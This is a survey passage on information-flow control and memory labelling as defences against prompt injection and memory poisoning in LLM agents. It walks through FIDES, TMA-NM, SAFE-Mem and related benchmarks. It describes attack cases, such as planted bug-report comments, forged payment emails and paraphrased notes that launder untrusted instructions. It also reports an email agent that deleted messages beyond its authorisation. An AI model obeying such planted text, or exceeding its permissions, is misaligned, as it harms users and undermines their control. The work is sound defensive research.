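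Even endorsement does not help with some requests. If a user asks the agent to buy a laptop that meets some condition, the only evidence that a laptop qualifies may be the seller's own description. SA-CUA would have to leave the purchase to the user or trust the seller.

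## FIDES: an agent whose label falls when it reads untrusted text

CaMeL and SA-CUA keep untrusted text away from the model that plans. FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), a research system from Microsoft, lets the planning model read such text when it has to, then removes its permission to do anything important. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. Its enforcement is deterministic because ordinary software makes each decision by comparing labels, so the wording of an attack does not affect the outcome.

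### One label for the whole context window

FIDES has two integrity labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. Costa and colleagues write T ⊑ U, which means that information may flow from trusted to untrusted places but not back. This order is the reverse of Biba's, in which trusted is the greater level. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is U if either label is U, so it is equivalent to Biba's minimum. Data also has a confidentiality label, such as the set of people who may read it.

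The labels spread through the agent loop as follows:

1. The system prompt and the user's message start as trusted. Each tool result gets a label that depends on its source. A company database might be trusted, and a public web page is untrusted.
2. The program around the model keeps one label, ℓ, for the whole conversation. When a message with label m arrives, the new label is ℓ′ = ℓ ⊔ m.
3. The model's output takes the label of everything in the context window, because nobody can reliably tell which sentences influenced it. If the output is a tool call, the call has that label too.
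4. Before running the call, the program checks a policy. For a consequential tool, such as one that sends money, the policy requires the label T.
5. The result takes the join of the labels of the call, its inputs and any data the tool read. The program adds it to the conversation, and the loop continues.

The formula in step 2 is Biba's low-water mark, with the context window as the subject, although Costa and colleagues cite other work on information flow and not Biba. Step 4 matches Biba's condition on modifying objects, if a consequential action counts as a change to a high-integrity object.

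A FIDES policy applies to a tool, while Biba's condition depends on the level of the particular object. If a policy bars untrusted sessions from using the file-writing tool, the agent cannot write to its notes either, although Biba would let a low subject change a low file. The developer would have to provide a separate tool for notes or a policy that also depends on the file's name.

### Clearing the window

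Suppose the date library's agent works under these rules alone. It fetches the bug report and the stranger's comment, and its label falls to U. It can still read and summarise, but the program refuses every later consequential call or asks the maintainer to approve it, even if the call has nothing to do with the report. Microsoft lists this as a known limitation of its own version of FIDES, in which the rest of a run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the untrusted text.

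Dropping it amounts to the restart that Biba described. The safe course is to cut the conversation back to before the fetch rather than delete only the bug report, because everything the model wrote after reading the report also has the label U and may repeat the stranger's remark.

Microsoft is also considering labels that decay when the program compacts a long conversation. The summary should keep the label U unless the program removes the untrusted material or somebody endorses it.

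### Variables and narrow answers

FIDES delays the fall in the agent's label by hiding text that would lower it. When a tool result has a worse label than the context window, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It can also hide individual fields, so in a list of bank transfers the planner may see the dates and amounts but not the payment descriptions.

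As in Willison's two-model pattern, the planner can pass a variable to a tool without opening it. If it needs information from the contents, it can either open the variable, which lowers the window's label, or query a quarantined model. The planner specifies the type of answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. Software then restricts the quarantined model's output to that type, so the model cannot reply with a sentence.

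FIDES adds the type to the label. Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can hold:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string.

Here bool is a yes or no, enum is a choice from a fixed list, and string is free text. A yes or no drawn from the bug report has the label (U, bool). A developer can write a policy that allows a consequential action under (U, bool) but blocks it under (U, string). This works only if the type describes just the untrusted material in the context window, because the user's trusted request is itself free text.

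The table shows how both designs handle one request. The maintainer asks the agent to check whether the newest bug report is about leap years and, if so, to turn on the leap-year tests in the project's settings.

| Step | Label if the planner reads results directly | Label if FIDES hides them in variables |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction file and the request enter the window | T | T |
| The agent fetches the bug report and the stranger's comment | U | T, with the report in a variable labelled U |
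| A model works out whether the report concerns leap years | U, because the planner does this itself | T, with the quarantined model's answer in a variable labelled (U, bool) |
| The planner learns the answer | U | (U, bool) |
| The planner calls the tool that edits the settings | The program refuses or asks the maintainer | The call runs if the policy accepts an untrusted yes or no |

In the last column, the remark that everyone skips the slow tests never reaches the planner. The agent could complete this request without opening the report, but it would have to open the report to fix the bug.

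### The influence of one bit

An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, which is one bit for a yes or no and about 1.6 bits for a choice of three. An attacker cannot fit an instruction into so few bits, and Costa and colleagues consider a Boolean unlikely to lead to a prompt injection on its own. Accepting such an answer in a policy is a form of endorsement.

The harm the bit can do depends on the action that follows from it. In one of the FIDES paper's worked examples, a user wants a room at a particular Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model looks at the ratings and reviews and answers yes, and the agent books the room. Someone who writes a misleading review might be able to change that answer and so decide whether the agent spends the user's money, but could not send the user to another hotel. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated the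 same branch steering against CaMeL, using a screenshot instead of a question.

Untrusted text can also enter through a tool's inputs. In another example, the user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. After the quarantined model answers yes, the planner asks it to extract the date, time and guests, and passes these to the calendar tool without reading them. The one-bit limit applies only to the decision to create an event, and the email's sender supplies the event's contents. A policy could also require the tool's inputs to be trusted, but then the agent could not create the event from the email.

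The type also does not record the number of answers. The join of bool and bool is bool, so a window with twenty untrusted answers has the same label as a window with one. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ cases, about a million. The planner chooses the questions, so an attacker cannot simply spell out a message through the answers, but an agent that sorts twenty bug reports would take in twenty bits chosen by strangers. A policy meant to allow only one bit would need a separate counter.

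### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. They compared it with an ordinary agent and with one whose calls had to pass the same label checks. This second agent, which has the checks but not the variables, is close to a pure low-water mark, so its scores show how much that policy reduces task completion. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs.

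| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, checks only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, checks only | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four environments, the checks alone cut GPT-4o's score from 84% to 42%, and adding the variables raised it to 50%. With o1, FIDES reached 61%. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but GPT-4o still requested the list of channels, which lowered the label. Travel is the exception in the table because many of its tasks use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted session.

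Many of the banking failures were intended. In these tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, reading the file lowers the agent's label, and the program then blocks the payment. One task succeeded partly by luck. The user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The model flagged a transaction for its large amount without opening the payment descriptions, so the context window stayed trusted and the program allowed the password change.

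In the attack tests with GPT-4o, the ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 injections. FIDES without checks carried out 21, because the planner could still open a variable and act on its contents. With checks on, Costa and colleagues count no successful attacks on either agent. AgentDojo recorded three against FIDES, but they rejected all three after inspecting the runs by hand. The benchmark sometimes counted an attack as successful when the policy had blocked the call or deliberately allows the action. It also counted attacks that only changed the agent's wording, such as a planted recommendation to visit some place, which FIDES does not try to prevent.

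FIDES also completed about half the tasks when it was under attack, but such scores are hard to interpret. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections*, some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information the task requires. For example, no agent can pay a bill correctly if the planted text has replaced the bill's contents.

Two details of the set-up limit what the zero shows. The version tested did not restrict the quarantined model's answers to a type, so the result is not evidence that one-bit answers are safe. Costa and colleagues left out this restriction because they found it unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks. They also had to add labels, which AgentDojo lacks, and they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Every planted text therefore had the right label from the start. A developer who does not know where attacks will come from cannot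 ensure this.

### The release in Agent Framework

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software kit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker files a report that looks ordinary but contains an order to publish a file of passwords as a comment. If the model obeys, the labels change as follows:

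1. The agent reads the report. The session becomes untrusted and public.
2. It reads the password file, which the developer has labelled trusted and private. The session is now untrusted and private.
3. It tries to post the comment. The tool accepts only public information, so the program refuses the call or asks the user.

If the report had instead told the agent to overwrite a project file, the integrity label would have blocked the write, because the developer does not let untrusted sessions use the file-writing tool.

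In this example the planner reads the report directly, but by default Agent Framework hides untrusted results in variables, as the research system does. The developer can also turn enforcement off and keep the labels to see what a configuration would have blocked, which serves the same purpose as Biba's audit.

Microsoft's two descriptions of unlabelled data conflict. The release post says that a tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, and asks readers whether a stricter default would be better. The framework's documentation says that output from such a tool counts as untrusted, so a forgotten label causes a refusal rather than a breach. But it also says that an individual content item without a label is treated as trusted, and that a tool with no declared label passes on the combined label of its inputs.

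These rules conflict when a tool fetches a web page from an address the user typed. The default for tools labels the page untrusted, but the rule about inputs labels it trusted because the address was trusted. A developer can avoid this conflict by declaring a label for every tool that brings in outside text.

### A wrong first label

Like Biba's policies, FIDES depends on people assigning the right labels. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trusted, though their design allows a different label where appropriate.

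Suppose the maintainer of the date library reads the stranger's comment in a browser, copies it into the chat and asks the agent to update the project's instructions. The whole message, including the comment, has the label T. Because the agent fetches nothing, its label never falls, and the edit to the instruction file passes every check. If the agent had fetched the same comment with a tool, the program would have refused the edit.

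Labelling the whole message U would be no better, because the maintainer's own request would then be untrusted too. The application would have to separate the request from the quotation. Agent Framework can label individual items of content, so a chat window could save pasted text as a separate untrusted item. The user could still defeat this by retyping the comment. Microsoft's general safety advice for the framework leaves validating inputs to developers.

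A restored conversation raises a similar problem. *Trusted Message History*, in the documentation for another agent kit, Strands Agents, says that the agent treats its message history as trusted input. If an application loads that history from a source it does not control, a forged entry can misrepresent what a tool returned. The agent's label would not fall when the agent read this history unless the application had kept the history's old labels or assigned new ones.

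Labels based on where text is stored can be wrong in both directions. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an extension to the server through which agents read from GitHub. The extension marks files and issues from public projects as untrusted and those from private projects as trusted. If a colleague copied a customer's email into a private issue, the customer's words would get the label T. The date library is public, so even the maintainer's own instruction file would be marked as untrusted. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent can use these labels if the user turns on an experimental setting. Like FIDES, it keeps a single label for the context window, but so far it applies its policies only to selected tools.

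Costa and colleagues mention that a system might raise a document from U to T after a prompt injection detector has passed it, but they warn against relying too heavily on such detectors. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the detector would be an endorsement procedure that nobody has certified for every input. It would also be unsuited to the date library case, because it looks for instructions and the stranger's remark contains none.

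### Language-based agent control

Hiding text in variables protects the planner's label, but FIDES's quarantined model has no tools, so it can only answer questions. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) instead give the reading to a sub-agent that has tools but can lose access to them. They cite Biba's 1977 report and call their policy a "low watermark". Under this policy, when a model reads untrusted data, its privilege falls to that of the data's source.

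ELBA, a system by Zhou and colleagues, requires the agent to act by writing short programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it may have. ELBA checks each program's type before running it and returns any error to the model for correction. LIO, an existing Haskell library, keeps a current label for the running computation and lowers the label's integrity each time the computation reads untrusted data. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for correctly typed programs also holds when agents write parts of them.

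A parent agent can start a sub-agent inside an isolated block. When the sub-agent reads the untrusted text, its label falls but the parent's does not. The sub-agent can still use any tools its new label permits. When it finishes, the parent receives the result sealed and labelled. The parent can pass the sealed result to a tool, which checks the label, but opening the result would lower the parent's label too.

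Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18, so the falling label still blocked much legitimate work. ELBA also took about three times as long as CaMeL, because it calls the model again as new data arrives.

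None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against either system, even with the policies off. The attacks were apparently too weak to show whether a defence was good or the model was just cautious. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a sub-agent was about to read planted text, they replaced its whole prompt with that text, so that it received the attacker's order as its task. In 735 runs per model, 114 to 310 attacks succeeded without policies. With policies on, none succeeded, but the number of completed tasks fell from 494–558 to 294–351.

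This is better evidence than a test with a fixed set of attacks, because the result doesn't depend on the model's ability to recognise an attack. It still depends on the labels, since the test assumed that ELBA could identify the source of each text.

In the date library, a sub-agent of this kind could read the bug report, look through the source code and write a fix, which a quarantined model without tools could not do alone. The parent would keep its permission to edit trusted files, but the fix would have a low label. The parent could pass the fix, without reading it, to a tool that submits proposed changes, and the maintainer would endorse it by reviewing and accepting it. Zhou and colleagues note that Prudentia, a later system built on FIDES, lets the user endorse data in this way while the agent is still running.

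## Labelled memory: notes that outlive the session

FIDES labels a running conversation, but the label disappears when the conversation ends, while the agent's notes remain. If the notes are unlabelled, the next session can start with a clean context window, load a sentence that came from a stranger, and still have full permission to act on it. Several research systems from 2026 therefore label the notes themselves.

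### The path through a notes file

Notes form an information transfer path in Biba's sense. One session can read a stranger's web page and write a note, and a later session can read that note and change a file or make a payment. Biba's theorem applies to this path only if the note keeps its integrity label. If the memory system stores only the text, the later session has no label to check.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write the loop as two equations:

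cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ), Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ).

Here xₜ is the user's request in session t, and Mₜ₋₁ is the memory that earlier sessions left behind. The function ρ retrieves cₜ, a part of that memory, and the program adds it to the context window. When the session ends, U updates the memory from τₜ, the record of what the agent did and read. An attacker only needs to get text into one tool result in one session. U may store that text in different words, and ρ may return it weeks later.

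Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems, and all were susceptible. Sometimes the later session retrieved the original entry. In other cases, a session that had already obeyed the planted note wrote new entries repeating it, so deleting the original would no longer have cleaned the memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside content also led the commercial assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save invented memories about their users.

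### How often planted notes take effect

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how far malicious content gets along this path. Its 310 cases cover programming, office work and daily life. In the first stage of each case, the agent encounters malicious content during an ordinary task and may save it. In the second, a user makes a normal request that gives the agent a reason to search its memory. A separate third stage tests whether the agent can remove the bad memory and keep the good ones.

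They ran every case once on each of the 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory systems and three language models. The table shows the average share of all cases that reached each point.

| Point on the path | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent writes something to memory | 91.1% |
| The stored text contains the malicious content | 84.2% |
| The later session retrieves it | 76.1% |
| The agent adopts it | 53.7% |
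| The whole attack succeeds, including the harmful result | 50.3% |

The largest drop comes when the model has the note in its context and decides whether to follow it. Biba's ring policy leaves this kind of validation to the subject, and here it failed more often than it worked.

The whole attack succeeded 34% to 65% of the time, depending on the configuration, and no memory system was the safest in all of them. Replacing an agent's built-in notes with a system called Mem0 lowered the success rate for one agent program with all three models, but raised it from 34.8% to 48.7% for the other program with one of the same models. During cleanup, agents removed the malicious memory in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they also kept every good memory they were supposed to keep in only 56.1%.

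These figures do not measure how often a web page would take over an agent in everyday use. Chen and colleagues designed the later requests so that the planted note would be relevant, and in some cases the malicious content arrived as an ordinary user message. One of the three language models under test also judged most of the results, and it agreed with human annotators on about 91% of a sample.

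### Three ways to lose an origin

Storing a label beside each note is easy, but agents rarely copy text word for word, so it can be hard to tell which label a new note should get. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways a note can lose its connection to an untrusted source.

In the simplest case, the agent's own summary hides where an instruction came from. In Louck's example, a web page tells the agent to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves this in its own words, so the note looks like something the agent worked out for itself. Weeks later the user asks about backups, and the agent sends the list.

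A trusted tool can also repeat the text. If the agent passes a stranger's message to the company's own translation service, the result comes from a reliable tool, but the stranger still wrote its content. Finally, an attacker can plant the same claim in several places, so that a system checking whether sources agree will find that they do.

When the date library's agent summarised a stranger's claim, it noted that this project skips the slow tests but left out who had said so. It could have written the same note if the claim had come from the maintainer. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse. Two histories that contain the same claim from different sources become interchangeable once the agent has condensed them into notes.

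No filter that checks only the note can fix this. If both histories produce the same note n, a filter g must return the same answer, g(n), for both, so it either accepts the stranger's claim or rejects the maintainer's. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) includes a theorem that limits how well any text-only check can separate such records.

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise a note's label by any of these three routes. Let D(x) be the label that the defence gives to item x, and let T be any sequence of summaries, repetitions and planted agreement. The defence is non-malleable if, for every x and T,

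D(T(x)) ⊑ D(x).

The symbol ⊑ means "at or below", with trusted at the top, as in Biba's order. The idea comes from Cecchetti, Myers and Arden's (2017) work on non-malleable information flow. In such a system, someone who controls only low-integrity data cannot raise that data's integrity level, because only a trusted party can endorse it.

### TMA-NM's labels

Louck's system, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), fixes each item's label when the item enters memory. A monitor, ordinary software outside the model, assigns the label based on the channel the item arrived through, regardless of the item's wording.

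| Channel | Origin label | What the stored item may do |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own prompt | User | Support an action |
| An authenticated tool on an approved list | Trusted tool | Support an action |
| The agent's own writing | Agent | Inform answers |
| Web pages, documents, other people's messages and other tool output | Untrusted | Support no action, though it may appear in an answer with its source |

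As in CaMeL, a derived item takes the lowest label among its sources. The monitor does not analyse what happens inside a tool, so if any input is untrusted, the output is untrusted, even if the tool is on the approved list. The translated message would therefore stay untrusted. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, propose a similar rule, under which condensing a memory may preserve information but must not raise its source's authority.

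Louck names Biba's model as an ancestor of the rule that untrusted items cannot support actions, and Clark and Wilson's separation of duty as an ancestor of the rule for releasing those items. Louck summarises Biba as forbidding reading down and writing up, which is strict integrity. But TMA-NM lets the agent read untrusted notes and carries their label forward, so it works more like the low-water mark policy, except that the label that falls is on the data instead of the subject.

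Under TMA-NM, an untrusted value can support an action if at least two independent trusted parties confirm the value, for instance the company's supplier register and the bank, or if the user approves the action. The parties count as independent only if they have separate identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. Each user approval works once and covers one tool, value and amount, so it becomes void if the agent changes the payee afterwards. TMA-NM relies on this outside confirmation or approval, whereas Clark and Wilson's rule C5 accepts untrusted input after a certified procedure has checked the input itself.

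### One payment

Suppose the maintainer's agent also pays the bills for the date library's website. An email that seems to come from the hosting company announces a new bank account, and the agent saves the account number in its notes. Three weeks later, the maintainer asks the agent to pay the latest bill. The agent retrieves the note and proposes a payment to the new account. TMA-NM's decision rule works as follows:

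1. It identifies the value that matters for security, which is the payee's account number.
2. It collects every retrieved untrusted item that points to this account. The note is one, because it inherited the email's label. If there were none, the rule would allow the payment.
3. It counts the independent trusted parties that confirm the account. The maintainer's supplier register still has the old number, and the bank cannot match the new one to the hosting company, so the count is zero.
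4. If the count were two or more, the rule would allow the payment.
5. It looks for a fresh approval from the user for this exact payment. The maintainer phones the hosting company, learns that the email was a forgery, and does not approve.
6. It refuses the payment.

Small changes to the example lead to different results.

| Source of the account number | Result |
|---|---|
| The email and two more planted emails | The agent needs approval, because untrusted items do not count |
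| The email, confirmed by the register alone | The agent needs approval |
| The email, confirmed by the register and the bank | The payment goes ahead |
| The maintainer typed it in the request | The payment goes ahead |
| The model made it up | The payment goes ahead |

The last row follows from a literal reading of the rule, which stops only values that untrusted items support. The rule does not stop an invented number, because no untrusted item supports it.

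The maintainer could have approved the payment without phoning anyone, and TMA-NM would have treated the forged account as properly endorsed. The system logs each decision in a chain of entries, and altering an old entry breaks the chain after it, so an investigator could at least find out who approved what.

### The model check and the benchmark

Louck wrote a small formal model of the system with three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a threshold of two trusted parties. A program examined all 3,270 reachable states and found none in which an untrusted item authorised an action without a proper release. When Louck replaced the rule with one that relied on the text or on a record of how the item was derived, the program found a three-step attack: write an untrusted item, paraphrase it, and act on it.

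Louck also checked that no single step from a state meeting a set of stated conditions can break the safety property. A handwritten argument extends the result to any number of notes and sessions, but there is not yet a complete machine-checked proof.

The check also assumes away a difficult part of the problem, because a paraphrase in the model can change an item's text and derivation record but never its origin label. The result therefore shows that the rule is safe if the labels survive, but not whether a real program can work out which notes influenced which value. Louck acknowledges this gap. For example, an agent might piece together an account number from several fragments in its context window, and the monitor could miss the connection.

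Louck then tested TMA-NM on eight language models from six vendors. The comparison included a defence that scores notes by their content and one that tracks which notes each new note came from, as Ouyang and Hou (2026) propose in *MemLineage*. A third labels data within one session, in the style of CaMeL and FIDES.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded after losing their origin | Honest but unconfirmed actions that ran without approval |
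|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracking derivation | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Labels within a session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every honest action that two trusted parties had confirmed was allowed in all five rows, so TMA-NM did not get its zeros by blocking everything. Each of those zeros comes from 192 runs of one type of attack, so the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

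This preprint has a single author, who tested their own design and rebuilt the rival defences. The rebuilt version of CaMeL and FIDES assumes that stored memory is clean and gives it no label, so its attack figures match those of an undefended agent. A developer using FIDES could label everything from the notes file untrusted. The program would then block consequential calls once the planner had read such a note, including many legitimate ones. The 68% figure is therefore better evidence about unlabelled memory than about the two systems.

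Some of Louck's smaller experiments are more informative. In one, repeated with three models, Louck had a language model score each memory for malice and tried different cut-offs. The cut-off that stopped every attack also blocked every honest action, and the strictest one that allowed every honest action let through 25.9% of the attacks. In another, Louck assumed that an attacker had taken over some of the trusted parties. Compromising one party was not enough to release a payment, but when two independent parties were compromised, 67% of attacks succeeded.

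### Signatures, revocation and sealed notes

In MemLineage, whoever writes a note signs it cryptographically. The signature covers the note's trust label and its list of sources, so nobody can change them unnoticed between sessions. But a signature on an agent's summary proves only that the agent wrote it. MemLineage therefore estimates how strongly each earlier note influenced the new one, for example by asking a second model. A note inherits an untrusted label if every link back to an outside source is stronger than a set threshold.

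This lets the agent keep using a note that merely shared a context window with a stranger's text. Biba's rule would lower the label in that case, because it counts every read. However, MemLineage can lose a label when its estimates are too low. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before. The fifth link's weight is therefore 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. A threshold of 0.30 works for a single summary but loses the label by the fifth, so they recommend 0.10 or lower for chains of that length.

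By contrast, *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) gives derived memory the lowest authority among its inputs, without making estimates. The paper credits this rule to Biba's low-water mark policy. It also treats the model itself as a lowest-authority input, because planted text may steer what the model writes. This is stricter than Biba's policy, which lets subjects keep their level as long as they read only trusted data. Even the model's note of something the user said keeps the lowest authority until the user approves it. The design also refuses an invented account number, because a value with no traceable source gets the lowest authority.

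ClawMMU's main addition is a way to withdraw trust later. Each stored item has a counter that starts at zero and rises by one when the item's owner revokes or corrects it. Anything derived from the item records the counter's value at the time. If the maintainer discovers that the hosting company's email was forged and revokes it, the email's counter rises to one. The agent's note still records zero, so the system stops trusting the note without finding and deleting every copy. The current counters are stored outside the agent's checkpoints (saved states a user can return to), so restoring an old checkpoint does not make the note valid again. Hu and colleagues have not yet implemented the design.

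*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extends Willison's two-model pattern to memory. The planning model gets only handles, which are the names of untrusted notes. A person or another model decides whether to release a value after a confirmation gate displays the exact text, its source and the user's original request.

Jiang and colleagues proved two properties with a computer-checked proof for a single user. Every input to a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the gate approved for that tool. Their other theorem concerns two runs, r₁ and r₂, that start in the same state and receive the same input from the user but have different untrusted notes:

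DT(r₁) = DT(r₂) ⟹ B(r₁) = B(r₂).

DT(r) is everything the gate displayed in run r, along with the decisions, and B(r) is the planning model's behaviour. Untrusted notes can affect the planner only through what the gate displayed, so a reviewer knows to look there. But approvals are broader than in TMA-NM. Once the maintainer confirms an account number for the payment tool, the agent can use it with that tool again for a different amount.

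AgentKernel, a proposed operating system layer for agents (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), labels each memory item, whereas FIDES has one label for the whole context window. Suppose the date library's notes file has 40 lines, one of which came from a stranger. A single label for the file would have to be low, so the other 39 lines would be untrusted too. With a label on each line, the program could load the 39 trusted lines and leave out the stranger's.

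The finer labels help only if the program uses them before the model reads the notes. If the program loads all 40 lines, the model's next output must take the low label, as in FIDES. Item labels therefore work best with selective retrieval, or with sealed notes like PerMIT's.

### The cost of notes that stay low

If every note that comes from outside text stays at the low level, the agent can remember what it has read but cannot act on it. Louck's tests give some idea of how much this limits the agent. The share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77% without the rule that two trusted parties can release a value. Louck does not know how often two such parties exist for routine actions.

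In the date library, they probably would not. Suppose the agent learns that the tests finish sooner when run in parallel. No register or bank can confirm this, and even the test output would be untrusted if the library contains strangers' code that the maintainer has not endorsed. The maintainer would have to approve each use of the lesson.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, measured a larger downside to TMA-NM when they tested it against their own system. Recall in the table is the share of the user's explicit requests to remember something for which the agent could later answer correctly.

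| | GPT-5.6-terra | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 26.7% | 49.8% | 10.9% | 41.1% |
| Attack success, TMA-NM | 2.7% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Attack success, SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 6.2% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Recall, no defence | 75.9% | 79.5% | 71.5% | 78.3% |
| Recall, TMA-NM | 9.6% | 9.6% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Recall, SAFE-Mem | 86.3% | 85.9% | 84.3% | 83.1% |

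TMA-NM's recall fell sharply because most of what users asked the agent to remember had arrived together with outside content. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since this test scores answers and Louck designed TMA-NM to control only actions. Li and colleagues had TMA-NM withhold everything derived from outside content. When they applied it only to security-relevant values, 39.4% of attacks succeeded. The low recall still shows what would happen if a developer extended the lowest-label rule to everything an agent says.

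SAFE-Mem reduces this cost by allowing the same note for some purposes and not for others. It ranks claims by how much they can bind the agent:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission.

Each claim c has a kind κ(c), which is what the claim tries to be, and an authority α(c), which is the strongest kind its source may establish. The agent may use the claim up to the level

λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c)).

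Li and colleagues cite Biba for the minimum. A stranger's comment has only the authority of a description. The agent can repeat the remark if the maintainer asks what people have written about the slow tests, but SAFE-Mem withholds it if the maintainer asks which tests to run before saving a change, because that answer requires a rule. This is probably the best treatment of the stranger's comment in any of these systems, because the agent keeps the information without treating it as an order.

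This approach depends on a language model to decide what kind of answer each request needs. When GPT-5.6-terra chose between a description and anything stronger, its choice matched human labels on 94.0% of requests. A user who tells the agent to remember a page's advice raises that advice's authority, so an attacker could try to persuade the user instead of the agent. A false description also remains available as a description.

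### Permissions that change without an attacker

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) found in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* that an agent's notes can contain false permissions even when nobody is attacking the agent. "Endogenous" means the error comes from the agent's own record-keeping. The agent's record of permissions changes while the real permissions stay the same.

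In one of their examples, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier for up to $6,000. A later amendment limits the permission to lunches. Then a routine entry in the purchasing system lists the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The entry has no authority to change anyone's permissions, but the model that maintains the notes adds refreshments to the list of things the buyer may order. When someone later requests $6,000 of refreshments, the agent places the order.

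Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models as note writers and two as executors. The executors had only the notes and a new request, and neither had made mistakes when given correct notes. Hidden software kept the true permissions and scored each action. The table gives averages over tasks in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance.

| How the writer kept its notes | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted actions taken |
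|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated in stages | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, written once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated in stages | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the full history every three stages | 4.3% | 96.0% |

With structured records updated in stages, the writers created false permissions for up to 45.4% of forbidden requests. Once a false permission was in the notes, the executors acted on it in 99.0% of trials. Correcting the notes removed nearly all of these errors, so the notes were the cause.

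Origin labels would catch only some of them. The purchasing system is presumably a trusted tool, so TMA-NM would give its entry a high label. But the entry may be accurate and still have no authority to grant a permission, like the central bank's table of exchange rates. SAFE-Mem could make that distinction if it treated the entry as a description.

A forgotten amendment is harder to detect, because the old permission did come from the approver. Cerruti and colleagues point out that checks on origin miss a permission with the right source but the wrong scope or date. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a supplier's document describes a temporary payment procedure and the agent's note omits the procedure's expiry date. ClawMMU's counters could help with the amendment if the software recognised it as a correction to the earlier permission.

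In Clark and Wilson's terms, the note writer is a transformation procedure that nobody has certified. One bad update produces an invalid state, and every later update starts from it. Rebuilding the notes from the full history resembles going back to the original receipts, but the benefit may not last. In a small purchasing test, agents took 2.5% of forbidden actions when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

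Cerruti and colleagues also tried limiting the model to extracting changes from each new batch of messages. Ordinary software then adds the changes to a permanent log and calculates the current permissions. A certifier could inspect that software, but the model can still extract the wrong change.

In February 2026, according to Cerruti and colleagues, an email agent deleted more than 200 messages that its owner had only asked it to review. The agent had been told to ask the owner before acting, but it lost that instruction when the program compacted a long conversation. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* proposes that whatever authorises an agent's actions should receive the user's own messages, complete and in order, instead of a summary. The instruction to ask first would then still have been available when the agent began deleting.

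## Tests of whether a model can keep instructions and data apart

A model may follow a stranger's instructions instead of the user's, even when the user's are still in its context window. CaMeL, FIDES and the labelled memory systems therefore put their checks in ordinary software outside the model. Much of that software would be unnecessary if models could reliably tell instructions from data. Several research groups have tried to teach models the difference and to measure how well they learn it.

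### When reading amounts to invoking

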